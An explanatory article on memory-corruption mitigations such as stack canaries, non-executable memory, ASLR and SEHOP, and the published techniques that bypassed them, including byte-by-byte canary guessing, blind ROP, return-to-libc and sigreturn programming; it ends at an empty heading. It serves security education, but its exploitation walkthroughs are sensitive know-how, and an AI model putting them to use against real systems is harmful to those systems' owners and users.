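# Generic exploit mitigations and the attack techniques that bypassed them

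## What is a generic exploit mitigation?

A generic exploit mitigation is a defense that tries to make a whole class of attacks fail without fixing the bugs they exploit. It is usually built into the compiler, the operating system or the processor, so a program's developers have to do little or nothing. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone violate its security. An exploit is an input or a program that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants, such as running the attacker's software on the victim's machine.

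Most generic mitigations address memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the intended object, or keeps using an object after freeing its memory. C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems, browsers and office programs, do not check for either mistake. The problem is still large after about three decades of defenses. *CodeMechanic* (2026), a paper on automatic patching, cites a count for 2025 in which memory corruption accounted for 25 of the 31 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that had no fix yet) in real use.

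Fixing bugs one at a time is slow. *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (Cook, 2017) put the average lifetime of a security bug in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, at five years. Nobody can patch a flaw that only an attacker knows about. Microsoft's *Mitigating Software Vulnerabilities* (2011) argued for mitigations because they do not depend on any single vulnerability, so they can also cover unknown ones. In a later series of posts, Microsoft (2013) called two Windows defenses, DEP and ASLR, "generic" because they target attackers' techniques rather than a specific class of flaw. Data execution prevention (DEP) is Microsoft's name for non-executable memory, where the hardware prevents data pages from running as code. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places code and data at unpredictable addresses.

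### Memory, and one small overflow

A running program's memory is a long row of bytes, each with a numeric address. A pointer is a variable that holds an address, which the program uses to reach other data. The program's instructions are stored in the same memory, and the processor keeps the address of the next one in a register called the instruction pointer, so an attacker who controls that register can choose what the program executes next.

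The two regions of memory that matter most here are the stack and the heap. The stack holds functions' working data. When one function calls another, the program saves a return address on the stack, which marks where to resume in the calling function, and then reserves space for the new function's local variables. The heap holds objects whose size or lifetime the programmer cannot fix in advance. The program requests a block from an allocator, uses it and frees it. The allocator may then hand out the same block again. Either region can also hold function pointers, which are variables that contain the address of a function and let the program choose at run time which function to call. C++ programs use tables of function pointers.

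Lecture slides by Xu (2025), in *Exploit mitigation*, use about the smallest vulnerable program there is: a function that reads text from the user into a buffer of 16 bytes and never checks the length. Suppose the text is a name. On a 64-bit machine, in the simplest layout, the stack around the buffer looks like this:

```
lower addresses
   bytes  0-15    buffer for the name       <- writing starts here
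   bytes 16-23    saved frame pointer       (bookkeeping for the caller)
   bytes 24-31    saved return address      <- the processor goes here next
higher addresses
```

A 15-letter name fits, with one byte left for the zero that marks the end of a string in C. A 20-letter name does not fit, and the program keeps writing into the saved frame pointer. A 32-letter name also replaces the return address. When the function finishes, the processor continues at the address now stored in bytes 24 to 31. If those bytes are just the end of a long name, the program almost certainly crashes, but an attacker can choose them to make the program continue wherever they want. In the classic form of the attack, which Polychronakis (2023) diagrams for students in *Exploit Mitigations*, the input also carries the attacker's own instructions, known as shellcode, and the new return address points to them.

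### Out of bounds, and after free

The overflow is a spatial error, meaning the program uses a pointer that has left the bounds of its object. A spatial error does not have to involve a long run of bytes. For example, a program may keep a table of three functions and let the user pick one by number. If it does not check the number, a request for entry 50 makes it read unrelated memory and treat the value there as the address of a function to call.

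The other kind is the temporal error, or use after free. Xu's slides give an example with two types of record. Type A holds the address of a function in its first field and an identification number in its second, and type B has these fields in the opposite order. The program frees a record of type A, but a copy of the pointer to it survives somewhere (a dangling pointer). The program then creates a record of type B, and the allocator reuses the block that was just freed. Later, some code follows the old pointer, treats the record as type A, and uses the first field as the address of a function to call. That field now contains a number, which may have come from a user. Every write stayed inside its object, so a check for overruns would not detect the error.

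### From a bad pointer to four kinds of attack

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) puts all such attacks into one model of six steps. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper in computer security.) The model is mainly useful for showing the step at which each defense acts.

In step 1 a pointer becomes invalid, because it leaves its object's bounds or because the program frees the object. This is harmless until step 2, when the program reads or writes through that pointer. Full memory safety, which lets a program access objects only within their bounds and lifetimes, would stop every attack at this step. Memory tagging, a recent mitigation, also tries to stop attacks at step 2. The hardware labels memory blocks and pointers, and stops an access when the labels differ. The older mitigations all act after step 2.

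At step 3, attacks differ by what the bad access touches. The most direct attack overwrites the program's instructions, and is called a code corruption attack in the model. Operating systems prevent it by making code pages read-only. The exception is the just-in-time compiler in every major browser, which produces new code while the program runs and so needs the page to be writable briefly.

Attackers more often attempt a control-flow hijack, as in the example with the name. Here step 3 changes a code pointer, meaning a return address or a function pointer. The new value has to be the address of something useful (step 4). ASLR acts at this step, because an attacker who cannot work out the address does not know what value to write. In step 5 the program has to use the corrupted pointer, either by returning from a function or by making an indirect call or jump, whose target it looks up in memory.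 A stack canary protects returns. It is a secret value that the compiler places between the buffer and the saved return address, and the program checks it just before the function returns. A 32-letter name would overwrite the canary before reaching the return address, so the check detects the overwrite but does not prevent it. Control-flow integrity (CFI) covers this step more broadly by checking that each indirect jump, call or return goes only to a permitted target.

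In step 6 the attacker's chosen code runs. Non-executable memory blocks code that arrived as data. If the attacker has picked code that the program already contains, the model includes no policy to stop it at this step, because the processor is running valid instructions from a valid place.

A data-only attack corrupts data but leaves code and code pointers unchanged. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a variable that records whether the current user is an administrator. An overflow changes it from false to true, and the program then reads it and runs exactly as its code prescribes. A canary catches this only if the overflow also overwrites the canary, and neither CFI nor non-executable memory applies. A general defense has to protect all variables, because which ones are important depends on what each variable means in each program.

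The last outcome is an information leak, in which the program outputs memory contents that should have stayed private. Attackers mostly use leaks to help with other attacks, since leaked memory can contain the addresses that ASLR hides or the value of a canary.

An attacker can go through the model more than once. Step 3 may corrupt an ordinary pointer, and the resulting invalid pointer is step 1 again. For example, a program that prints an error message follows a pointer to find the text. If an attacker changes that pointer, the program prints whatever is at the new address, so a write error has led to a leak. Real exploits can take several rounds. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in a *SoK* on the Linux kernel, trace an exploit for a 2021 flaw in which a heap overflow leads to a use after free, then to leaks of kernel addresses, and only then to a control-flow hijack.

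The kernel study by Hu and colleagues, based on 121 public exploits since 2015, divides an attack into three phases: causing the corruption, turning it into a capability such as reading or writing memory at will, and using that capability to reach a goal. They call this complementary to the 2013 model by Szekeres and colleagues, which counts a hijack as successful once the attacker's chosen code starts to run. The kernel study also covers what the attacker uses that code for, typically gaining higher privileges on the machine.

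Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) identified three policies then in wide use: canaries, ASLR, and W^X, which allows a memory page to be writable or executable but never both. All three mainly counter code corruption and control-flow hijacks. Programs had little protection against data-only attacks and leaks, except that ASLR makes it harder for an attacker to redirect a data pointer.

### Bug fixes, memory safety and sandboxes

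In the example with the name, a bug fix is one line of code that stops reading after 15 characters. It repairs only that function, and the program still works for somebody with a long name. Canaries cover every overrun of the same shape in every function that has one, including overruns nobody has found, but when a canary detects damage, it can only end the program. Szekeres and colleagues describe this as the basic trade-off between fixes and mitigations. *CodeMechanic*, whose automatic patches also end the program, presents it as trading availability for security, because a possible takeover becomes a denial of service. Cook thinks the trade is worthwhile because an annoying reboot is better than going weeks without knowing that someone has a back door into the system. The trade is less attractive for a server that an attacker can crash on demand.

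A mitigation must almost never raise a false alarm, because a false alarm also ends the program, and it must add little enough overhead to stay switched on. Both requirements separate it from a sanitizer, a testing tool that inserts similar checks to find the exact faulty statement. *SoK: Sanitizing for Security* (2018) points out that developers tolerate slowness and some false reports from sanitizers because they run sanitizers only in testing.

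How general a defense must be to count as generic is partly subjective. Microsoft's *Software defense* (2013) separates mitigations tied to a particular developer mistake, such as writing past the end of a stack buffer, from those that break a technique many attacks share. By that standard, DEP and ASLR are generic, and the stack canary is borderline at best. The canary is still generic in a looser sense, because it can be applied without anyone finding or fixing the bug.

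Memory safety removes the errors themselves. New code can get it from memory-safe languages such as Rust; old C and C++ code mostly cannot, at least at a price that vendors have been willing to pay. Erlingsson (2025), in *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety*, argues that most of the benefit is available anyway. His case starts from a modest goal, to stop attackers gaining complete control, and he would reach it by combining four protections that are already in production use somewhere:

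- stack integrity, which keeps pointer errors away from return addresses and local variables
- control-flow integrity, so that calls reach only compatible functions
- heap partitioning, which keeps different kinds of object in separate regions so that one cannot take another's place
- pointers that an attacker can neither forge nor guess

Erlingsson acknowledges that these protections only "contain the effects" of missing memory safety. An attacker could still corrupt data and make the program run sequences of calls that its code permits. If the program contains an interpreter, such as a browser's JavaScript engine, corrupting the interpreter's input might be enough to take over. His optimism rests partly on Apple's record since 2019, but that record covers only one company's devices, and several defenses changed at once, so it doesn't show how much each protection contributes.

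A sandbox, by contrast, assumes that an attacker may compromise a program and limits which files, system services and other programs the compromised program can reach. Szekeres and colleagues leave sandboxes out of their model for this reason, and Erlingsson treats them as complementary. Usage varies, though, and Polychronakis lists sandboxing among exploit mitigations, next to DEP and CFI.

### Secrets and rules

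Cook divides the kernel's defenses into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defense works because the attacker does not know something, such as the value of a canary or the ASLR offset. A deterministic defense enforces a rule that holds whatever the attacker knows. For example, the processor blocks writes to read-only memory.

The strength of a secret depends partly on how many values it could have. If a program picks its secret at random from N equally likely values and picks a new one after each failed attempt, an attacker who guesses k times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k. According to Microsoft, the code of a 64-bit program had 8 bits of randomness in its location before Windows 8. N is then 256, and about 180 guesses give an even chance of success. Windows 8 could give heaps and stacks 24 bits, or 16,777,216 possible values, for which an even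 chance takes about 11.6 million guesses. A wrong guess usually crashes the target, and much of the practical value of a probabilistic defense is that these crashes are easy to notice.

Once a leak lets the attacker read the secret, k is 1 and the probability is 1, however many bits the secret has. How much this matters depends on how powerful the attacker is assumed to be. *Kernel Self-Protection*, in the Linux kernel documentation, assumes a worst case in which an ordinary local user can already read and write any kernel memory. A canary is worthless against that attacker. The kernel's developers still keep canaries, and the document calls such defenses meaningful, because many actual bugs give an attacker much less access.

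Deterministic defenses fail differently, because an attacker seldom has to disable one to get past it. Cook's point that disabling one would require already having control of the system is fair, but it doesn't cover these bypasses. Non-executable memory can enforce its rule perfectly and still not stop an attacker who reuses code already in the program, because that attack doesn't need to run code from non-executable memory.

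Defenses that rely on secrets and those that enforce rules can both be understood by what they assume an attacker must do or cannot know. For the main mitigations, these assumptions can be stated briefly.

| Mitigation | Step in the 2013 model | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tagging | 2, using the bad pointer | The pointer and the memory it reaches have different labels | Rule, with an element of chance in the labels |
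| Read-only code | 3, changing the code | The attacker must alter existing instructions | Rule |
| ASLR | 4, supplying an address | The attacker cannot learn where code and data are | Secret |
| Stack canary | 5, returning from a function | The attacker must write through the canary and cannot learn its value | Secret |
| CFI | 5, any indirect transfer | The attack needs a target outside the permitted set | Rule |
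| Non-executable memory | 6, running the code | The attacker must bring new code | Rule |

These assumptions depend on one another. Non-executable memory pushes attackers to reuse code that is already present, which is a serious obstacle only if they don't know where that code is. Polychronakis calls DEP highly dependent on ASLR because, without randomization, an attack that reuses existing code is trivial to construct. ASLR in turn depends on the program not leaking an address, and in the 2013 model any memory error is a potential leak.

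## What do stack canaries detect, and what gets past them?

The stack canary dates from late 1997, when researchers at the Oregon Graduate Institute announced StackGuard, a modification of the GCC compiler. They named the canary after the birds that miners carried underground to warn of gas. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) describes the modification, which is fewer than 100 lines long. The modified compiler adds instructions to every function that place the canary at the start and compare it with a stored copy at the end. Developers have to recompile their programs but do not have to edit them.

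With a canary added, the stack in the example of the 16-byte name looks like this on 64-bit Linux:

```
lower addresses
   bytes  0-15    buffer for the name       <- writing starts here
   bytes 16-23    canary                    (one zero byte, seven random bytes)
   bytes 24-31    saved frame pointer
   bytes 32-39    saved return address
higher addresses
```

The program copies the name byte by byte in ascending order, so it cannot reach the return address at byte 32 without first overwriting the canary in bytes 16 to 23. The check tests only the canary, because a changed canary means the return address may have changed too. A 20-letter name therefore also ends the program, even though it stops well short of the return address. A 16-letter name goes unnoticed because only the string's terminating zero lands outside the buffer, and it overwrites a canary byte that is already zero.

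Microsoft's compiler has an equivalent option, /GS, which is on by default. According to Microsoft's */GS (Buffer Security Check)*, a program computes its "security cookie" once for each module (a program file or library), when Windows loads it. The compiler adds the cookie only to functions with a buffer that looks dangerous, which excludes an array of four characters, for example. Such rules save time but leave some vulnerable functions unprotected. Microsoft's *Enhanced GS in Visual Studio 2010* (2009) cites MS07-017, a flaw in the Windows code that reads animated cursors. The cookie would have stopped attacks on this flaw if the compiler had applied it more widely.

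### Random values and terminators

An attacker who knows the canary can include it at the right place in the overflow and pass the check. Cowan and colleagues therefore had each program generate random canaries at startup, with a different one for each function.

A terminator canary works even if the attacker knows its value. It consists of bytes at which C's text-handling functions stop, such as the zero that ends a string and the line feed that ends a line. To reproduce it, the attacker has to include a zero, but the copying stops there, before the return address. The canary does not help if the program reads a given number of bytes whatever they contain, as network software often does. Linux combines this with a random canary by making one byte zero and the other seven random, which leaves 56 bits to guess.

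A stack canary is effective only if the write is contiguous, the attacker cannot reproduce the canary's value, and the attack needs the function to return. Attackers have found ways around all three conditions.

### Damage done before the check

A function can use corrupted data before it returns. On the Bugtraq security mailing list, Steve Bellovin recalled a login program in an early version of Unix that kept its "logged in" flag next to an input buffer. An attacker there does not need to change the return address. Tim Newsham (1997) objected more generally on the same list in December that StackGuard protected only return addresses and left other local variables, global data and the heap exposed. Cowan (1997) agreed the same day, and claimed only that StackGuard stopped most of the attacks he had been able to obtain.

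The experiments by Cowan and colleagues support both points. They took published exploits for eight vulnerable programs, each of which gave the attacker a command shell, and reran them after recompiling the programs with canaries. None of the exploits worked. Two of them, against Perl and SuperProbe, did not target a return address and had failed only because the canaries shifted the layout of memory. Both worked again once the researchers adjusted them. Two other exploits, against Samba and a web page counter, became public only after StackGuard existed, which supports the claim that it can stop attacks on unknown bugs. However, the people who wrote the original exploits did not know about canaries, and Cowan and colleagues note that changing the stack layout alone would stop most exploits of the time. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well canaries work against an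 attacker who plans for them.

Compilers later began rearranging the stack. ProPolice, an extension to GCC, places buffers next to the canary, so that an overflow hits the canary before reaching other local variables. But the compiler cannot rearrange the contents of a single object. Microsoft warns that if a C++ object contains both a buffer and a pointer to its virtual function table, an overflow can corrupt that pointer without touching the canary.

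An overflow can also target function parameters. On 32-bit Windows they sit beyond the return address, so an overflow that reaches them also destroys the cookie, but the function may use them before it checks the cookie. Litchfield (2003), in *Defeating the Stack Based Buffer Overflow Prevention Mechanism of Microsoft Windows 2003 Server*, considers a function that writes its result through a pointer parameter. An attacker who has corrupted the pointer can direct the result to the master copy of the cookie, which Windows kept in ordinary writable memory. If the result is predictable and the overflow has put the same value in the stack cookie, the check passes. Litchfield recommended making the master copy read-only. Microsoft's *Security Improvements to the Whidbey Compiler* describes a different fix, in which the compiler copies vulnerable parameters below the buffers and the function uses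 the copies.

An attacker can sometimes take control even after the canary check detects an overflow. When the cookies differed, Windows Server 2003 ran a lot of code before ending the program, including the code that offers to report the fault to Microsoft. Litchfield showed that an attacker who had already corrupted the right pointers could take over while this code ran, and argued that the program should immediately pass control to the kernel and terminate there.

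### Windows exception handlers

Litchfield's more general attack exploited exception handling on 32-bit Windows. When a program divides by zero or touches an invalid address, Windows looks for an exception handler, a function the program has registered to deal with the problem. The list of handlers is on the stack, and each record holds the address of the next record and the address of a handler function, so an overflow that runs far enough can replace a handler's address. The attacker then needs an error to occur before the function returns, and the overflow can often cause one by running off the end of the stack. Windows calls the address the attacker chose, and the cookie check never runs.

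Microsoft had foreseen part of this. Windows Server 2003 checked a handler's address against a list of legitimate handlers stored in each module, and refused any handler located on the stack. This defense is known as SafeSEH, after the /SAFESEH linker option that produces the lists, which came with Visual Studio 2003. But Windows still accepted a handler whose address lay outside every loaded module. Litchfield found suitable instructions at such addresses, and also found a legitimate handler that an attacker could misuse. He guessed that Microsoft allowed these addresses because blocking them would have broken one of its own programs.

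Handler overwrites became a standard technique. Microsoft's *Preventing the Exploitation of Structured Exception Handler (SEH) Overwrites with SEHOP* (2009) reports that about 20% of the exploits in Metasploit, a widely used public collection, used them. This figure doesn't measure how common they were in actual attacks. SafeSEH required vendors to rebuild every module, and it could not fully deal with handlers outside any module.

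SEHOP, the replacement, works without rebuilding programs. Windows puts a known record at the end of the handler list when a thread starts, and before calling any handler it follows the list to check that it still reaches that record. Each record stores the address of the next record before the address of its handler, so a contiguous overflow overwrites the link before it reaches the handler. The link therefore acts as a canary. SEHOP also depends on ASLR, since an attacker who knew the right address could write a valid link. Microsoft turned SEHOP on by default in Windows Server 2008 but left it off in Windows Vista SP1 because Microsoft didn't have enough data on which applications would break.

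### Writes and leaks that bypass the value

Cowan and colleagues expected that attackers could occasionally skip the canary. If a program copies an array of records with unused padding between them, the canary might fall into a gap and stay intact. They thought such bugs would be rare and hard to exploit. A bug that was easier to exploit turned up in yaSSL, an encryption library that the MySQL database used. The library used a length supplied by the attacker to calculate where to start writing, so the attacker could start directly at the return address.

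Heap memory errors, such as the use after free with two record types, do not overwrite a canary, so improving the canary would not help detect them.

A leak from one function's stack can expose the canary for many others too, because in current implementations they share one value.

### Guessing one byte at a time

How hard a canary is to guess depends first on how the system generates it. Litchfield judged the canaries of ordinary programs on Windows Server 2003 too random to predict. Drivers, which run inside the Windows kernel, had more predictable canaries. *Windows Kernel-mode GS Cookies and 1 bit of entropy* (j00ru, 2011) found that on Windows XP, Vista and 7, the only unknown input to these canaries was the system's count of clock ticks, which an attacker could estimate closely.

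The 56 random bits in Linux's canary allow 2^56 values, about 72 million billion. An attacker who has to guess the whole value at once needs half that many attempts on average, which would take more than a million years at 1,000 attempts a second.

Many servers make guessing the canary far easier, because a main process creates copies of itself (workers) to handle connections and replaces any that crash. On Linux, it usually creates them with the fork system call, which duplicates the parent's memory, including the canary. Every worker therefore has the same canary, including replacements.

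Suppose the program with the 16-byte buffer is such a server, and that it reads raw bytes. The attacker sends 16 bytes of filler, the canary's first byte, which is known to be zero, and a guess for the second byte. The other six bytes of the canary are not overwritten. A wrong guess crashes the worker and closes the connection, while a correct one leaves the canary unchanged and the server replies normally. After at most 256 attempts, the attacker knows that byte and moves on to the next. Finding all seven unknown bytes this way takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts, and about 900 on average. Guessing them all at once would take up to 256^7 attempts, because a crash would not reveal which bytes were wrong.

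In *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues (2014) built a complete attack on this known trick. They first used it to guess the saved frame pointer and return address, which come after the canary on the stack. This gives the attacker an address inside the program despite ASLR.

Because of non-executable memory, the attacker then has to reuse the program's own code. Return-oriented programming (ROP) chains short pieces of it, called gadgets, but the attacker normally needs a copy of the program to find them. Bittau and colleagues developed blind ROP, which needs no copy. Their tool replaces the return address with a candidate address and checks whether the connection stays open. Most candidates crash the worker process. A few, called stop gadgets, make it pause or carry on, which keeps the connection open. The tool then tests each new candidate by placing a stop gadget after it. If the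 connection stays open, the candidate ran and returned cleanly, and varying the values between the two shows how many of them the candidate removed from the stack. Once the tool has found enough gadgets, it makes the server send its own program code over the network, and the attack proceeds as ordinary ROP.

"Hacking Blind" tests its tool on three targets: the web server nginx with a real flaw from 2013, an older version of MySQL that used the vulnerable yaSSL library, and a small server written by a colleague. The researchers had no access to the small server's source code or compiled program.

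| Target | How the attack dealt with the canary | Requests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's server | Guessed it byte by byte | 1,950 | 5 minutes |
| nginx | Guessed it byte by byte | 2,401 | 1 minute |
| MySQL with yaSSL | Wrote past it | 3,851 | 20 minutes |

The attack on MySQL worked only because the bug let the researchers avoid the canary altogether. MySQL picks a new canary when it restarts after a crash, so the result is not evidence that guessing works. Guessing also requires the attacker to control exactly where the overflow stops and to reach the same machine each time, which a load balancer may prevent. nginx logs every crash, which could reveal the attack, though a minute may be too short for anyone to react.

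Bittau and colleagues recommend that servers start each worker as a fresh program, so that it gets its own canary and memory layout. Any byte the attacker has learned is then useless after the next crash. Windows has no equivalent of fork, so its workers already start this way. Servers can also delay the restart after a crash. With the 30-second delay that one Linux security patch uses, the 2,401 requests against nginx would take up to 20 hours instead of one minute, but anyone who can trigger a crash could then keep the service slow.

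### Why compilers still add them

Canaries usually add little overhead. Cowan and colleagues counted seven extra instructions per function call. In their tests, GCC took 7% longer to compile a program when GCC itself was protected by canaries, while a small indexing tool that calls functions constantly took 80% longer on a short job. They also built a version that made return addresses read-only while a function was active, which guessing could not defeat, but its most thorough form raised the time for that short job from 0.55 seconds to 255 seconds. Compilers have since become more selective about which functions they protect, and Microsoft's *Hardening Stack-based Buffer Overrun Detection in VC++ 2005 SP1* reports little if any slowdown from /GS.

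With a canary in place, a plain contiguous overflow of a stack buffer is no longer enough to hijack a function's return. The attacker also needs a leak of the canary value, a server that keeps restarting with the same value, or a bug that lets them write elsewhere or use the corrupted data before the canary is checked. Shadow stacks, which keep a protected second copy of each return address, would also catch a write that skips the canary and changes the return address. But they miss an overflow that stops before the return address, which a canary can still detect.

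Cowan and colleagues also hoped that if an overflow could only crash a service, developers could fix it in the next release instead of rushing out a patch. Waiting is safe only if the canary stops attackers from exploiting that bug, and Microsoft's *GS cookie protection* (2009) cautions that this depends on the exact vulnerability, even in a function that has a cookie.

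## How did attackers respond to non-executable memory?

An attacker who gets past a stack canary may next face non-executable memory, which relies on page permissions. An operating system manages memory in pages, blocks that are usually 4,096 bytes long, and records whether the program may read each page, write to it or run it as code. The processor checks these permissions at every access. In the example with the 16-byte name, the buffer is on a stack page, which is writable but not executable. If an attacker points the return address at instructions in the buffer, the processor raises a fault instead of running them, and the program normally ends. W^X combines non-executable data pages with read-only code pages.

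### From a patch to a bit in the processor

The x86 processors of the 1990s could not mark individual pages as non-executable, so a program could run any page it could read. Solar Designer worked around this in Linux with segments, an older x86 feature that can limit the range of addresses from which a program runs code. His patch kept the stack outside that range. Some ordinary programs needed an exception because the GCC compiler sometimes places small pieces of code, called trampolines, on the stack. *2nd Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec* (Solar Designer, April 1997) presented a version meant to keep such programs working, and *Non-executable stack* (Solar Designer, May 1997) added logging of attempted exploits.

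The patch left the heap executable. Solar Designer explained in 1998 that making it non-executable would have required a different limit for each program, which Linux could not easily provide at the time. More programs also generated code on the heap than on the stack, though he did not think this was much of a reason to leave the heap executable.

PaX, another Linux patch, later implemented W^X for all of a program's memory, and OpenBSD adopted a similar policy. Red Hat released Exec Shield in 2003, which again relied on the segment limit, so if a program made a page high in memory executable, every page below it lost its protection. AMD and Intel then added a permission bit for each page, which AMD calls NX (no execute) and Intel calls XD (execute disable). Windows began using the bit in XP Service Pack 2 in 2004, under the name DEP. The check slows programs very little because the hardware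 does it.

Non-executable memory was still only partly deployed years later. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2011) found in *Q* that Windows 7 enforced DEP only for programs marked as compatible, which Java, QuickTime and VLC were not. Debian's standard Linux kernel offered no protection on processors without the no-execute bit, and some virtual machines did not provide the bit by default.

### Returning into the library

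Within weeks, Solar Designer described the return-to-libc attack, which bypassed his own patch. Almost every Unix program loads libc, the standard C library, which includes functions that start other programs. On 32-bit x86, functions read their arguments from the stack, next to the return address. An overflow can therefore replace a return address with the address of a library function and write that function's arguments after it. When the vulnerable function returns, the processor runs the library function as if the program had called it. The library's code is in executable memory, so the hardware doesn't block it.

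In *Non-executable stack patch* (June 1997), Solar Designer expected the method to work best for an attacker who already had an account on the machine and could look up the library's addresses. A remote attacker had to know or guess the exact version of the library. He gave the example of a malicious web page that crashes the browser because the attacker guessed wrong. The user is unlikely to keep reloading the page and give the attacker more guesses.

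That August, Solar Designer published working exploits and a countermeasure in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*. The countermeasure moved the libraries to addresses that contain a zero byte. Most overflows of the time copied text, and the copying stopped at a zero byte, as it does at a terminator canary. The attacker could still end the input with the address of one function, but could write nothing after it and so could not choose the function's arguments.

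This defense held for about five months. Rafal Wojtczuk argued in *Defeating Solar Designer's Non-executable Stack Patch* (1998) that there were at least two generic ways past the patch. One was to return into the function that copies strings. Most programs use it, so they contain their own entry point for it, at an address without a zero byte. An attacker could make it copy injected code from the stack to another data area, where the patch still let code run.

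Solar Designer agreed with most of this. He ended his reply by saying that attackers could bypass the patch, but that there was still a reason to use it and that people should still fix known overflows. He argued that these attacks take longer to adapt to a particular system, which gives an administrator a better chance of noticing them, but he offered no measurements to support this.

Between 1999 and 2001, other people showed how to call several library functions in a row. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Return-Oriented Programming* (2012), credit John McDonald with the version that mattered most in practice. Operating systems provide a function that lets programs change the permissions of their own memory. McDonald's attack reuses library code to call this function and make a page executable, then runs ordinary injected code from that page. Basic W^X restricts the permissions a page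 has at any one moment but does not prevent them from changing later. Some systems have closed this gap. Fedora's standard security policy, for example, stopped programs from making memory both writable and executable, with a few exceptions for compatibility.

### A program made of returns

Return-to-libc was public before Intel and AMD changed their processors to support W^X. According to Shacham's *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007), people thought the change was worthwhile anyway because they believed return-to-libc was limited in two ways. An attack that could only call one function after another supposedly could not branch or loop, as injected code can, and the library's maintainers could remove the most dangerous functions. Shacham showed that neither limit held, because an attacker does not need to call whole functions.

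His building blocks are sequences of two or three instructions that end in a return. A return instruction takes the value at the top of the stack, continues at that address, and moves the stack pointer (the register that marks the top of the stack) to the next value. Normally the value is a genuine return address, but an attacker who controls the stack can replace it with the address of any instruction in the program. If that instruction begins one of these sequences, the return at the end takes the next address from the stack.

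Suppose that a program happens to contain these three gadgets:

- Load: take the next two values from the stack, put them in registers A and B, and return.
- Add: add B to A, and return.
- Store: take the next value from the stack, treat it as an address, write A there, and return.

An attacker who wants to write 12 into some variable could leave the stack like this:

```
lower addresses
   address of the load gadget     <- replaces the return address
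   5
   7
   address of the add gadget
   address of the store gadget
   address of the variable
   address of whatever runs next
higher addresses
```

When the vulnerable function returns, the load gadget puts 5 in A and 7 in B. Its return starts the add gadget, which leaves 12 in A. The next return starts the store gadget, which takes the variable's address from the stack and writes 12 to that address. Non-executable memory allows this because the processor only reads the seven values on the stack as data, and all the instructions come from the program's own code pages. The list on the stack acts as a program, and the stack pointer marks the current position in it, as the instruction pointer does for normal code.

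Such a program can also make decisions by changing the stack pointer. Adding to the stack pointer skips part of the list, and subtracting from it goes back to an earlier part, which makes a loop. For a conditional jump, the chain compares two values to get 0 or 1, multiplies the result by the distance to skip, and adds the product to the stack pointer. If the comparison gives 0, the chain continues without skipping anything.

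A set of gadgets that can access memory, do arithmetic and make conditional jumps is Turing-complete, so it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. Shacham built such a set from the C library of one Linux release.

This result was less important to working attackers than it sounds. Roemer, Shacham and colleagues call it "irrelevant as a practical matter" on ordinary systems, because a short first stage can make memory executable and then run injected code. They credit Solar Designer, McDonald and others for the attacks used in practice on those systems. Full ROP matters where memory permissions can't be changed, and their examples are the iPhone and the Sequoia AVC Advantage voting machine. For the voting machine, researchers assembled a Turing-complete gadget set by hand from only 16 kilobytes of code.

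### Instructions that nobody wrote

Removing all the useful sequences from a library is hard, partly because many of them do not appear in the code its programmers or compiler produced. Instructions on x86 vary in length and can start at any byte. Shacham compares x86 code to English without spaces or punctuation, where "address" also contains "dress" and "theaddress" contains "head". If the processor starts in the middle of an instruction, it will probably find other valid instructions there, since most byte sequences decode to something.

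The return instruction is a single byte. If a program's bytes were random, one in 256 would be a return, so a C library of 1.3 million bytes would contain about 5,000. Real code is not random, but the same byte often appears inside longer instructions or as part of a number. Shacham's search program finds each return byte and works backwards, checking whether the one byte before it forms a valid instruction, then whether the two bytes before it do, and so on up to the longest possible instruction. Each match gives a new gadget, and the program repeats the search from there. It found thousands of sequences, even though Shacham had designed it to skip many of those that the compiler had put there on purpose, which an attacker would also use.

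On MIPS processors, every instruction takes four bytes and starts at a multiple of four, so attackers can't find unintended instructions by jumping into the middle of one. Shacham therefore limited his 2007 claim to x86. The following year, he and his colleagues built a Turing-complete set of gadgets on SPARC, which also has fixed-length instructions, using only sequences that the compiler had intended. Unintended gadgets make the attack easier, but attackers don't need them if there is enough code.

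Some developers have still tried to reduce the number of gadgets. *Removing ROP Gadgets from OpenBSD* (Mortimer, 2019) describes work on both intended and unintended ones. Szekeres and colleagues doubted in their *SoK* that removing gadgets could be enough, because some remain and attackers can still reuse whole functions. Even so, removal can leave an attacker without a gadget they need, particularly in a small program.

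### Other processors, jumps and signals

By 2011, researchers had extended ROP to ARM, PowerPC and two families of small embedded processors, AVR and Z80. Meanwhile, several proposed defenses were designed to detect ROP by its returns. A ROP chain executes a return every few instructions, which normal code rarely does, so a monitor could raise an alarm when returns came too close together. Other defenses checked that each return went back to where the matching call was made.

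*Return-Oriented Programming without Returns* (Checkoway, Davi and colleagues, 2010) showed how to avoid checks on return instructions. A return takes an address from the stack and continues execution there. One instruction that takes the address from the stack and another that jumps to it have the same effect. The researchers found enough such sequences in large Linux and Android libraries for a Turing-complete set on both x86 and ARM. Chaining code through indirect jumps in this way is generally called jump-oriented programming. Defenses that check only returns miss it, but checking every indirect transfer, as in CFI, would cover both returns and jumps.

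Erik Bosman and Herbert Bos presented another variant in 2014, which exploits how Unix-like systems handle signals. A signal is a notice from the operating system that interrupts a program, for example when a timer runs out. The kernel saves the processor's registers on the stack and runs the program's signal handler. When the handler finishes, the program makes a system call (a request to the kernel) named sigreturn, which restores the registers from the saved copy.

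In the basic design, the kernel does not check that it wrote the saved copy of the registers. An attacker can put a forged copy on the stack and return to code that makes the sigreturn call, and the kernel then loads every register with the attacker's values. An ordinary chain may need several gadgets to do this, and the available gadgets differ between programs. Signal-return programming needs very few, and on some systems of the time the necessary code was at a fixed address, so the same attack could work against different programs with little change. Bosman and Bos proposed a fix similar to a canary, in which the kernel stores a secret value with the saved registers, mixed with their location on the stack, and checks it before restoring them.

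### Building the chain automatically

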